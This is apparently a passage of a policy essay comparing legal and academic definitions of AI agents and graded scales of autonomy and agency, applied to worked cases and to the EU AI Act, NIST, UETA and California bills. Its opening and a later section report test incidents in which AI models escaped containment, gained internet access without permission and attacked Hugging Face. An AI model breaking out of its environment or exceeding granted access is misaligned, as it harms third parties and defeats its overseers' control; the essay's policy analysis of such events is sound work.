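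The newest of the three models in Anthropic's incidents stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest carried on. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

### Intended effects or possible effects

The European Commission's response depends on the same difference between what the operators intended and what happened. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, but it exempts research, testing and development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was examining OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes both sides of the dispute, drawing on that report.

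Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, argues that the Act plainly does not apply to testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. An unnamed Commission official accepts that the Act is not enforceable during testing, but says it becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

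The question was still unsettled as of 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its requests for information.

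Scannell's reading depends on the activity's purpose, while the official's depends on its effects. The OECD's incident monitor also goes by effects. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the event as an incident because it led to a cyberattack, even though it began as a test. Classifying by effects is sensible for counting harms, and perhaps for imposing fines, but it is less useful for prevention, because a duty that begins with the break-in cannot require anyone to secure the test environment beforehand.

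A preventive rule has to consider what a run could do. It can count only what the system could do with the access it actually has, or it can also count what a capable model could do with access it might gain by breaking through its restrictions. The table applies each approach to the incidents and to two of the test cases.

| Run | Intended outside effects | Actual access at the start | Access a capable model might gain |
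|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search with no network connection | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered while disconnected |
| Anthropic's test runs | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's test runs | Not covered | Only if the shared internal server counts | Covered |
| Transfer agent | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Intended effects are the worst basis for a definition, because they would exclude both sets of test runs. A definition based on actual access would have covered Anthropic's runs, provided that somebody tested the connection instead of relying on the documents. OpenAI's runs are harder to cover, because the models reached the internet through weaknesses that its staff had not known about.

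A definition that counts any access a model might gain could cover a mathematics project that only searches for proofs, because almost any networked computer has security flaws. One way to limit the rule is to compare the strength of the barrier with the model's ability to get past it. A weak model behind an ordinary firewall could stay outside the definition, while a model that has broken out of similar environments in tests would fall within it unless its operators used stronger isolation. Mathematicians could then keep a powerful proof search exempt by running it on a machine with no outside connection, or accept monitoring if they need one.

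Developers would have to supply the evidence for such a comparison, and the Commission has begun to ask them for it. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Commission's requests cover whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

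## Graded scales of agency and autonomy

A yes-or-no test can only classify the thermostat and the coding agent as agents or non-agents, although they differ enormously. Some researchers therefore ask how much agency or autonomy a system has. Engineers have long graded machines this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can support regulation.

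Driving automation is unusually easy to grade because the task stays the same at every level and only the driver's share of it changes. Software agents also differ in their tasks, tools and surroundings, so most scales for them have several dimensions.

### The 2023 scales

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They named four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

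- *Underspecification*: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

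In their example of a literature review, someone using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) later attributed the new risks of agents to these four characteristics. One of them also fits long computations, since a climate model that forecasts a century ahead makes predictions over a long horizon without changing anything.

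In the same year, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed the word "agenticness" in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper. Agenticness has four components: the complexity of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the environments it can work in, its adaptability to unexpected events, and independent execution, meaning how reliably it succeeds with little supervision. Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and systems such as GPT-4.

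Because this scale measures success, an error-prone agent scores lower than a competent one with the same access. In a hypothetical case from the white paper, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, but it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The failure would lower the assistant's score for independent execution, but the purchase would count toward its directness of impact whether or not it was a mistake. Directness of impact, the characteristic from Chan and colleagues, is therefore the better guide to harm.

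### Profiles and minimum requirements

Neither 2023 paper explains how to assign a score. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines levels from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, which together make up a system's "agentic profile". *Nature* published a later version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, in August 2026.

- *Autonomy* starts at A.0, where the system acts only as its principal (whoever it works for) dictates. At A.1 it can do a single automated task, at A.3 it does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.
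- *Efficacy* combines how much the system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people.
- *Goal complexity* rises from one goal that the system pursues directly (GC.1), through goals that it breaks into subgoals (GC.3), to goals that it generates without limit (GC.5).
- *Generality* rises from one speciality (G.1) to every human cognitive task (G.5).

The efficacy level comes from a matrix, in which 3 stands for E.3. In a "mediated" environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who act on its output.

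| How much the system can change | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive impact | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Intermediate impact | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Constrained impact | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nothing, because it only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo A.3 for autonomy, E.1 for efficacy, GC.2 for goal complexity and G.1 for generality. They rate a Waymo self-driving car A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. The largest difference is in efficacy, since AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go.

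A bank payment does not clearly fit any column of this matrix. It is not simulated, no person stands between the software and the bank, and the software moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the matrix may need further dimensions, such as speed and reversibility. Both matter here, because the transfer agent is dangerous in that it acts quickly and its transfers are hard to reverse.

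They also suggest measuring impact by "empowerment", a number from 0 to 1 for how far an agent can influence its own future sensory inputs. A score below 0.33 means the impact is constrained, and a score of 0.67 or more means it is comprehensive. A transfer agent that stops after paying has no future inputs, so its empowerment is close to zero however much money it sends. The feedback test of the 1990s has the same weakness.

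Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines a scale with a threshold. A system must first meet three minimum requirements:

- *Measurable environmental impact*: its actions change its environment meaningfully and persistently.
- *Goal-directed behaviour*: it pursues objectives through multi-step planning and adapts them to the environment.
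- *State awareness*: it keeps an up-to-date representation of the environment, which persists between interactions.

Systems that qualify then receive one of three grades (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Bent added temporal coherence, the ability to operate consistently over time through memory, to the dimensions used in earlier scales. It is the closest of the five to persistence, but it depends on what a system remembers, not how long it runs. Bent rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as intermediate on temporal coherence because it stores a map and a cleaning history, but only threshold on goal-directed behaviour.

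### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that many writers conflate autonomy and agency, which a regulator could control separately. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends largely on the agent's tools.

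One example is an agent that can only use a calculator. It has low agency, but it has high autonomy because it runs continuously in the background and performs many unsupervised calculations. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The calculator agent is close to a long computation, and on this account, running unsupervised for a long time doesn't show what it can change.

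"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines five levels by the user's role. Its example uses the same model, tools, environment and request at every level to show that the level can change while these stay fixed. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What happens | Control the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
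| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and writes summaries on request | The agent acts only if the user invokes it or approves |
| L2 | Collaborator | They edit one plan and divide the work | Either can hand work to the other, and both see the progress |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which literature to explore further | The user can give detailed feedback |
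| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only for passwords and sign-offs | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design choice. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one do a simple, well-defined job alone. Capability limits which levels are sensible but does not determine the level. This seems right, and it matters for law because a regulator can far more easily order a company to add an approval step than to make a model less capable. Users can also change the level. Many experienced users of Claude Code switch on automatic approval, which moves the same product from L4 towards L5.

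Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on a set of tasks with no help. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would be L5. Otherwise, they would repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it reached that rate.

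This procedure makes an agent's level depend on its capability again. Suppose the required success rate is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone and 85% when someone approves or rejects its steps. The agent would count as L4 even if the company sold it without an approval step. Switching to a better model could raise it to L5 without changing the user's role. The certificate is supposed to limit how much autonomy an agent has, but the procedure measures how much it can handle. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds the same reliance on capability benchmarks in most evaluations of autonomy.

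*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades only what an organisation allows its agents to do. Agents at the lowest level act only when a person invokes them, while those at the highest have operational authority delegated by the organisation within set policies. An auditor could check an agent's level against the organisation's settings and records.

Feng and colleagues do not grade agency. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, supply five levels:

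1. The agent reasons only about material that someone gives it.
2. It uses safe local tools and has no access to external systems.
3. It reads external sources but cannot change them.
4. It makes external changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts.
5. It makes external changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

This scale is right to define reversibility as a property of the action, because a payment is no easier to recover if somebody approved it. Safin and Balta also argue that autonomy and agency are coupled. The less often people correct an agent, the narrower the range of actions it can perform reliably, so high autonomy calls for limited agency. They accept high autonomy for an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard, because it cannot alter official records. Their argument is about which combinations of autonomy and agency are wise,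 so it is compatible with Feng and colleagues' claim that every combination is possible.

### Scoring three cases

The proof search, the coding agent and the transfer agent are a good test of these scales. The scores below use Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions first, then Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels together with Safin and Balta's agency levels.

AlphaGo is the nearest precedent for the proof search. AlphaGo receives A.3 because it chooses its own moves while people start and end the games, and the proof search receives A.3 for the same reason. The search runs on a disconnected machine, which counts as a simulated environment, and its impact there is constrained, so it receives E.1. It pursues one goal through a long sequence of steps (GC.2) and does one kind of task (G.1). On the second scale, the user is an observer (L5) because nobody plans, advises or approves during the week.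 Agency is 2 because the proof checker is a safe local tool.

The coding agent can do the whole migration alone under agreed conditions, which fits A.4. Its lasting changes to several systems count as an intermediate impact, so its efficacy is E.3 if a company's servers are a mediated environment and E.4 if they are a physical one. The migration has many subgoals that the agent must put in order (GC.4), all within software work (G.2). The user is an observer (L5) if the agent never pauses, or an approver (L4) if it waits for the engineer before deleting the old records. Agency is 5 because some deletions are hard to undo, though a reliable backup could lower it to 4.

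The **transfer agent** automates a single task (A.1) with one consequential action, so its impact is constrained and its efficacy is E.2 or E.3, again depending on the column. It has a direct goal (GC.1) and one speciality (G.1). Safin and Balta name payments as an example of agency level 5.

The agent can defensibly be placed at either end of Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. It acts only when the user invokes it, which is the control required at L1. But if one looks at the steps that follow the request, it is closer to L5, because the user never sees the account number before the money leaves and cannot step in during the ten seconds. This second reading is better for assessing harm, because an attacker who tampers with the invoice exploits a step that the user does not see.

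| Case | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Autonomy by user's role | Agency by reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | A.3, E.1, GC.2, G.1 | L5 | 2 |
| Coding agent | A.4, E.3 or E.4, GC.4, G.2 | L4 or L5 | 4 or 5 |
| Transfer agent | A.1, E.2 or E.3, GC.1, G.1 | L1 or L5 | 5 |

The scales differ most on the transfer agent's autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels reflect how many tasks a system can do as well as how closely people supervise it, so a narrow system scores low even if nobody checks its work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that A.1 systems may need only simple measures, such as periodic review, because these systems act predictably. But if reviews are monthly, a payment to a fraudster could go unnoticed for weeks after the money has gone. The efficacy scale is supposed to account for that danger, but the transfer agent gets only a middling score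 on it.

If a law added the four levels together, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not propose, it would treat the proof search as more agentic than the transfer agent, even though the proof search is safer. The proof search would total 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the transfer agent at most 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. The levels are also ranks, not quantities, so there is no basis for counting a step in generality as equal to a step in efficacy.

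Autonomy levels based on the user's role don't reliably separate the proof search from the transfer agent either, since both can be L5. The agency levels do, because the proof search is at level 2 and the transfer agent is at level 5.

Bent's minimum requirements nearly reverse that result. Bent's framework includes abstract environments, such as mathematical theorem spaces, to allow for future systems. If each lemma the proof search establishes counts as a lasting change to such a space, the search has environmental impact. It also plans many steps and keeps a record that guides later ones. Bent calls for goals that adapt, and although the search's main goal is fixed, its choice of lemmas does adapt. The search therefore probably qualifies as an agent.

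The transfer agent changes its environment but keeps no memory from one request to the next, so it fails the requirement of state awareness if an "interaction" means a request. A statute that copied these requirements could cover the proof search and exempt the transfer agent, because the requirements count theorem spaces as environments and include persistent state. Limiting the environment to what lies outside the machine would exclude the proof search, but the transfer agent would still be exempt.

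Scales can rank the same behaviour in opposite ways. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran shell commands and managed files, and places them only at level 2 of Mirsky's 0-to-5 scale. Level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person, but on Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent designed never to hand over control is at the top. A contract that limited an agent to "level 3 autonomy" without naming the scale could permit what its drafters wanted to prevent.

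### Where a legal duty begins

A graded scale describes these systems better than a yes-or-no test, but a company has to know before launch whether it must register its product. A law can set the threshold for registration at a single cut-off, a set of minimum conditions, or the lowest level of a scale of increasing duties.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a cut-off that would rule out systems able to write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They think systems under some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. The cut-off suits their main concern, software that overrides human control, but it would be a poor general definition of an agent. It would exclude the transfer agent, which writes no code, and the coding agent as long as its permissions hold. A single cut-off also makes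 any error serious, since no duties apply to a system just below it.

A set of minimum conditions gives courts a checklist, but if all the conditions must hold, a developer can avoid the definition by failing to meet any one of them. A developer could avoid Bent's definition by erasing an agent's memory after every request, much as a company could have avoided the early version of SB 1106 by leaving out one listed capability. Requiring just one condition would make the definition too broad, because it would cover the payroll program, which has a measurable impact on its environment.

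Duties that rise with agency or autonomy have more support. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend periodic review at low autonomy and continuous monitoring with a means of override at high autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* applies stricter controls at the higher autonomy levels defined by Feng and colleagues. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes mandatory testing tied to agency levels, lower agency limits in sensitive sectors, insurance premiums based on measured agency, and a ceiling on agency for all developers.

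Insurance has the least need for a sharp cutoff, because premiums can rise gradually with the degree of agency. But insurers would first need a way to measure it. That proposal would measure how rigid a model's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. It would read these properties from the model's internal activations and adjust them with "sliders" running from −1 to 1. The method is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't measure what the agent has access to, which matters because an agent that transfers money can pay the wrong person even if its preferences are flexible and it has little persistence.

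A scale with five levels has four boundaries, and companies have a reason to keep their products just below each one. The advantage is that misclassification does less harm if neighbouring levels carry similar duties, because a product placed one level too low is exempt from only a few of them.

The lowest boundary, unlike the others, decides whether the law applies at all. Osmond and Jego, who see autonomy as a structural change and not a scale, would presumably draw it at the tool loop. A law could still have graded duties, with a yes-or-no condition for coverage and a scale for strictness. But a tool loop can also run inside a closed proof search, so the condition would have to include outside effects too.

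A law could plausibly start to apply at Safin and Balta's fourth level, where external changes begin. This threshold would exclude the proof search and include the coding agent and the transfer agent. It would also include the payroll program, which makes external payments, so the law would still need a condition limiting its scope to AI. The threshold would miss some harm, because an agent with read-only access can leak private information in the searches it sends.

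A system can cross a boundary between levels after someone has classified it, wherever that boundary is drawn. Feng and colleagues' certificates would lapse when a developer changed an agent's tools or environment. That rule covers planned changes, but it would not have covered OpenAI's test runs in July, when the models gained access to outside systems without anyone's permission and so moved up the agency scale during a run.

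## Official definitions and what they catch

The oldest definition of a software agent in wide legal use comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as any program or automated tool that works independently to "initiate an action" or to respond to what others send or do electronically, wholly or partly without an individual's review. The definition has no levels and does not mention intelligence. The West Virginia Legislature enacted it, and the federal law on electronic signatures, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has almost the same text.

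The definition supports a rule about contracts. Under Tennessee's version, which appears in Pocket Law's *Automated Transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also contract with a person. Without such a rule, contracts would be less certain, because a company could try to escape a deal by arguing that no human had agreed to it.

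The payroll program is an electronic agent, and the drafters would have wanted it covered because it sends payment instructions that nobody reviews. The thermostat also fits the literal wording, but the Act applies only to transactions, and a thermostat enters into none. The Act also imposes no duty to register or test electronic agents. If a legislature copied the definition into a registration law, that law would cover vending machines and automatic email replies. Whether a definition is too broad therefore depends on the duty attached to it.

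Today's AI agents are also electronic agents under UETA. If an assistant buys the wrong plane ticket, as in OpenAI's cheesecake example, its user has probably made a valid contract. UETA helps settle who has to pay, but doesn't limit what the assistant can buy.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines "AI system" and leaves "agent" undefined. Linklaters, a law firm, divides the definition into seven elements in its summary of the guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025. Three of them might be expected to separate agents from other software:

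- *Autonomy*: the system operates with "varying levels of autonomy". The guidelines require only some independence, so this element excludes systems that depend entirely on manual human control.
- *Adaptiveness*: the system "may" adapt after deployment. Because of that word, the Commission does not treat adaptiveness as decisive.
- *Inference*: the system infers from its input how to generate outputs. Linklaters considers this the key element.

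The outputs must also be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, but a recommendation is enough, so a chatbot meets this condition as easily as the coding agent does. The definition separates AI from other software mainly by requiring inference. According to the guidelines, basic data processing and systems with predefined rules are not AI, because they do not learn, reason or model as AI does. This excludes the payroll program and the thermostat.

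The passage on mathematical optimisation is the closest the guidelines come to exempting long computations. It excludes systems that use machine learning to speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, on the ground that they can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. For example, a weather model may use machine learning to approximate processes such as turbulence, so that the forecast takes less computing. A simulation that runs for days can therefore stay outside the Act even if it contains a neural network. The guidelines also exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote.

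This gives a sensible result for the weather model, but for a reason that does not carry over to other cases. The exclusion depends on how established and simple the method is, not on whether the program changes anything before it returns its answer. Another example in the guidelines is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocates power and bandwidth to match. That system steers events as they happen, which makes it a control process in Demski's terms. The proof search is a selection process, yet it would probably lose the exemption if a large language model suggested its steps, because such a model is hard to describe as basic data processing. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could draw the line elsewhere.

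*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from the European Commission's help desk for companies, reports broad agreement that agents must receive and process input from their environment and, on that basis, execute actions that "may interact with or affect their environment".

Taken alone, this wording covers very simple programs, such as the thermostat, which processes a temperature reading and switches on the heating, and the payroll program, which processes hours and sends wages. It is close to Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition and is open to the same objection. The "AI" in "AI agent" excludes both programs because it brings back the test of inference.

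Under that test, a proof search that uses a language model is an AI agent unless "environment" means something outside the machine. The Commission's example of an action is a function call, meaning a request from the model to run other software. The proof search makes such a call whenever it sends a step to its proof checker.

For now, whether a system counts as an agent makes little legal difference. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and states that they are not a separate category under the Act. The same rules apply to agents as to other AI systems, and most of those rules depend on how the system is used. Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that interact with people or generate content, and the requirements for high-risk systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028. Agent-like features matter more directly for the underlying models, because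 the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the model poses a systemic risk. A finding of systemic risk brings further obligations.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk and must meet the full set of requirements. An accounting agent that extracts data from invoices and triggers payments, nearly the same as the transfer agent, is high-risk only if it also evaluates creditworthiness. The Act therefore protects an applicant from unfair rejection much more than it protects a customer from a payment to the wrong account, a harm it leaves largely to other laws.

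### Security agencies and data protection authorities

In a January 2026 notice, NIST describes agents as systems "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments" and limits its questions to those that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excludes chatbots and systems that only retrieve documents, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously.

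The phrase about persistent changes separates agents from long computations better than any other wording in these texts. "Persistent" refers to the effect rather than the program, so a ten-second run that sends money counts if the transfer stands, while a week-long proof search with no outside connection does not. NIST can draw the line here because its subject is security. It wants to learn about hijacked agents, hidden backdoors and models that pursue the wrong objectives without any attacker, and all three matter more when the system can change something outside itself.

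However, the wording leaves a gap. NIST lists threats to confidentiality among the harms, but an agent that reveals a trade secret in a web search may change nothing outside except an entry in another company's log. A statute that borrowed the phrase should add the disclosure of information. It should also drop or define "planning", because a developer could argue that an agent with three obvious steps to take does not plan.

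A month later, NIST mentioned in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents can now work for hours. It gave this as an example of progress, and running time is not part of either description.

The OECD wrote its February 2026 survey to clarify terms, not to prevent a particular harm. The survey's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed and adapt to changing inputs. "Agentic AI" refers to several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives "over extended periods". A law regulating agentic AI in this sense would not cover the transfer agent, and it would cover the coding agent only if more than one model did the migration.

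Data protection authorities give more weight to memory. According to Osmond and Jego's summary, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) characterises agentic AI by complex goals, planning, outside tools and persistent memory. It reserves the term for a system that coordinates several agents. Its concerns include the possibility that such a system might find new uses for personal data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns of overly broad purposes and of access to more personal data than a task needs.

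*Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026) compares these definitions for the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The ICO describes an agent as software that can carry out tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy", which fits the payroll program. Its account of agentic AI is narrower and requires a language model or similar model connected to tools. Spain's authority defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives. That definition would include the closed proof search and arguably an ordinary chatbot, but exclude a trading agent built with another kind of model.

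Darous concludes that a system's agentic properties seem to come from its ability to act and to change the state of its environment. Darous treats memory as a source of risk, because stored histories let a system build detailed profiles of its users. Memory seems to fit better there than among the agentic properties. The scheduled assistant's notes make it a greater threat to privacy than the transfer agent, but they don't give either system its ability to do damage.

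China's official definition, by contrast, includes memory. According to Xinhua, three government bodies issued guidelines in May 2026 to promote agents and make their development more orderly. In Sinocism's translation, agents are systems with autonomous capabilities for "perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". If an agent needs all five, a transfer agent that keeps no memory between payments does not qualify. The guidelines are a policy document, so a court might never have to decide whether all five are required.

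In January 2026, Singapore also published a framework specifically for agentic AI. It describes agents as systems that plan and act independently over several steps towards a user's goal, and advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data agents can access. The transfer agent may take too few steps to fit this description, but limits on payees and amounts would still protect its user.

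### The search for a statute

No enacted statute appears to define "AI agent" in the current sense. Forkast (2026), a trade publication, reports that no country has a comprehensive law on AI agents, but a narrower law could still define the term. The evidence is better for the United States, where the Center for AI and Digital Policy told California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 1106 would be the first state or federal law to define agentic AI. Six weeks later, the Assembly Appropriations Committee stopped the bill by holding it in committee (*Suspense File Hearing*, 2026).

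The bill is still worth reading closely, because its supporters tried out four definitions and each has a different flaw.

The June version applied only to "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output involves chance. The Center objected that enforcement agencies would have to establish how stochastic a system was before any duty applied. A developer could also make a language model far less random by having it always choose the most probable next word, then argue that the law did not apply, even though the agent still had access to the bank account.

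The Center had complained that the June version required systems to meet all of several conditions, so its own proposal required them to meet only one. But the proposal also required "multiple coordinated AI agents", which would exclude a coding agent with one model. The committee suggested defining agentic AI as a system "composed of one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions and choose actions. This would include single agents, but it defines agentic AI in terms of agents without defining "agent".

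The author's replacement definition, which the committee adopted in July, covers a system that can pursue multistep or abstract goals by dividing them into tasks, adjusts its behaviour to results without waiting for instruction or consent, and can act in the world, for instance by running code or making purchases. The list of actions ends with "operating outside its own", without the noun that should follow.

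The second condition is a form of the feedback test from the 1990s and has the same weakness, because the transfer agent may have no results to adjust to before the money leaves. A regulator could reply that the system only has to be capable of adjusting, and a general-purpose model probably is. The outcome would then depend on whether "system" means the model or the product the company sells.

The replacement also exempts a system that responds only to direct prompts and "lacks network egress or shell access". Network egress is the ability to send data out of a network, and shell access is the ability to run commands on a computer. This exemption suits long computations better than the EU's passage on optimisation, because it depends on what a system can access rather than on the method it uses. A proof search with no network connection would qualify even if it used a language model, provided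 it could reach its proof checker without a shell.

The "or" is ambiguous, though. The drafters presumably meant a system with neither kind of access, but a company could argue that lacking one is enough. That reading could cover a transfer agent, which doesn't need a shell.

SB 1106 would have added agents to an inventory of California's own systems and to an analysis of threats to critical infrastructure. Mistakes in its definition would have had little effect at first. But the committee expected other laws to borrow the term, just as 13 sections of the state's codes had borrowed California's definition of AI within eighteen months.

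### Liability without a definition of agents

California had already taken another approach in AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that somebody else was at fault.

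A court can apply AB 316 without deciding whether the coding agent is an agent. If it deletes a customer's records, the developer and the business using it cannot defend themselves by saying that the software acted on its own. The same applies to the transfer agent, whether or not it plans, remembers or adjusts. The law needs a definition of AI, but the definition can be broad, because the owner of a system that never acts autonomously could not use this defence anyway.

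The payroll program falls outside the definition because its rules are fixed. Excluding it does no harm, because an employer who blamed a payroll error on the program's independent will would have little success under ordinary law.

The drawback of AB 316 is that it matters only once someone has suffered harm and sued. Inspectors can't use it to choose which systems to examine beforehand, and a legislature that wants registration, testing or an off switch still has to identify the systems that need them. The law also leaves open how to divide the blame. The developer may blame the customer's permissions and the customer may blame the model, as long as neither uses the system's autonomy as a defense.

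Some preventive rules can also avoid the problem if they protect a process. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a new law under which public comments at local government meetings must come from real people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) concerns a bill that treats the word "person" similarly in laws on public records and hearings. Such a rule has to distinguish people from machines, but it doesn't have to distinguish a scheduled assistant from a simple script, because it bars both.

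### The criteria compared

The table compares eight of the texts on the four candidate criteria. For SB 1106, it uses the July version.

| Text | Persistence | Environmental interaction | Goals | Self-initiated action | Purpose or harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, "electronic agent" | No | Acts or responds | No | One of two options | Doubt about unreviewed contracts |
| AI Act, "AI system" | No | Outputs can influence an environment | Explicit or implicit | No | Health, safety and rights |
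| European Commission on agents | No | Processes input and acts | No | No | Explaining existing rules |
| NIST | No | Lasting changes outside the system | Planning | No | Hijacking, backdoors, misaligned behaviour |
| OECD, "AI agent" | No | Perceives, acts and adapts | Specific goals | No | Clearer terms |
| EDPS, "agentic AI" | Memory | Uses outside tools | Complex goals | No | Misuse of personal data |
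| China's guidelines | Memory | Interacts and executes | Not explicitly | No | Orderly development |
| SB 1106 | No | Acts and adjusts to results | Multistep or abstract | Acts without waiting for consent | Threats to infrastructure, state use |

No text in the table sets a minimum running time. Two ask for memory, which a program can have without running for long.

Several of the texts require a system to have a goal, but none requires goal maintenance, meaning that the system keeps to its goal when circumstances or instructions change. They therefore put an agent that stops when told to in the same class as one that carries on. This is reasonable for deciding which systems a law covers, since an inspector would have to run a test to tell the two apart. But the law's duties, rather than its definition, then have to address the danger of a system resisting correction.

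All of the texts include some form of environmental interaction, but most require only that the system act on something. Few also require the results to change what it does next. The weaker requirement works better for the transfer agent, because its one harmful action comes last.

The next table applies three of the definitions to the six cases, on the assumption that the proof search, the coding agent, the scheduled assistant and the transfer agent all use language models.

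| Case | UETA | European Commission on agents | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Covered | Not covered, because it is not AI | Not covered |
| Thermostat | Covered by the wording, without effect | Not covered, because it is not AI | Not covered |
| Proof search | Makes no transactions | Covered if the proof checker is its environment | Not covered |
| Coding agent | Covered, for instance when it rents a server | Covered | Covered |
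| Scheduled assistant | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Transfer agent | Covered | Covered | Covered if it plans |

NIST's description gives the best results, even though NIST wrote it to keep replies to a consultation on topic. Its one doubtful result comes from the word "planning".

### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Osmond and Jego think that nearly all official texts misunderstand how agents work. They object to vocabulary such as the claim that a system "reasons" or makes "judgment calls". They also rightly reject definitions that require several agents, since a single agent can do plenty of harm. Their most important objection is to the idea that autonomy comes in levels.

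They argue that adding a tool loop to a language model changes the system's structure as well as its degree of independence. They say a single scale of human involvement treats a chatbot and an agent as if they differed only in how closely people watch them. This is a fair point, because a chatbot that nobody supervises still cannot delete a file.

The criticism fits the AI Act less well than Osmond and Jego suggest. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" makes clear that a system can be AI whether its user approves every step or none, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* reads it this way. The phrase does not assign duties by level. The criticism better fits the Commission's power to consider a model's level of autonomy when it designates systemic risks, because the same model can run with or without a tool loop.

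Autonomy can also vary within a tool loop. Osmond and Jego define it as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the resulting action. Suppose the coding agent makes 1,000 tool calls during its migration. Its owner may require confirmation for all of them, for the 20 that delete something, or for none. The loop is the same each time, so even by their own definition autonomy comes in degrees, and a regulator has good reason to care how autonomous an agent is.

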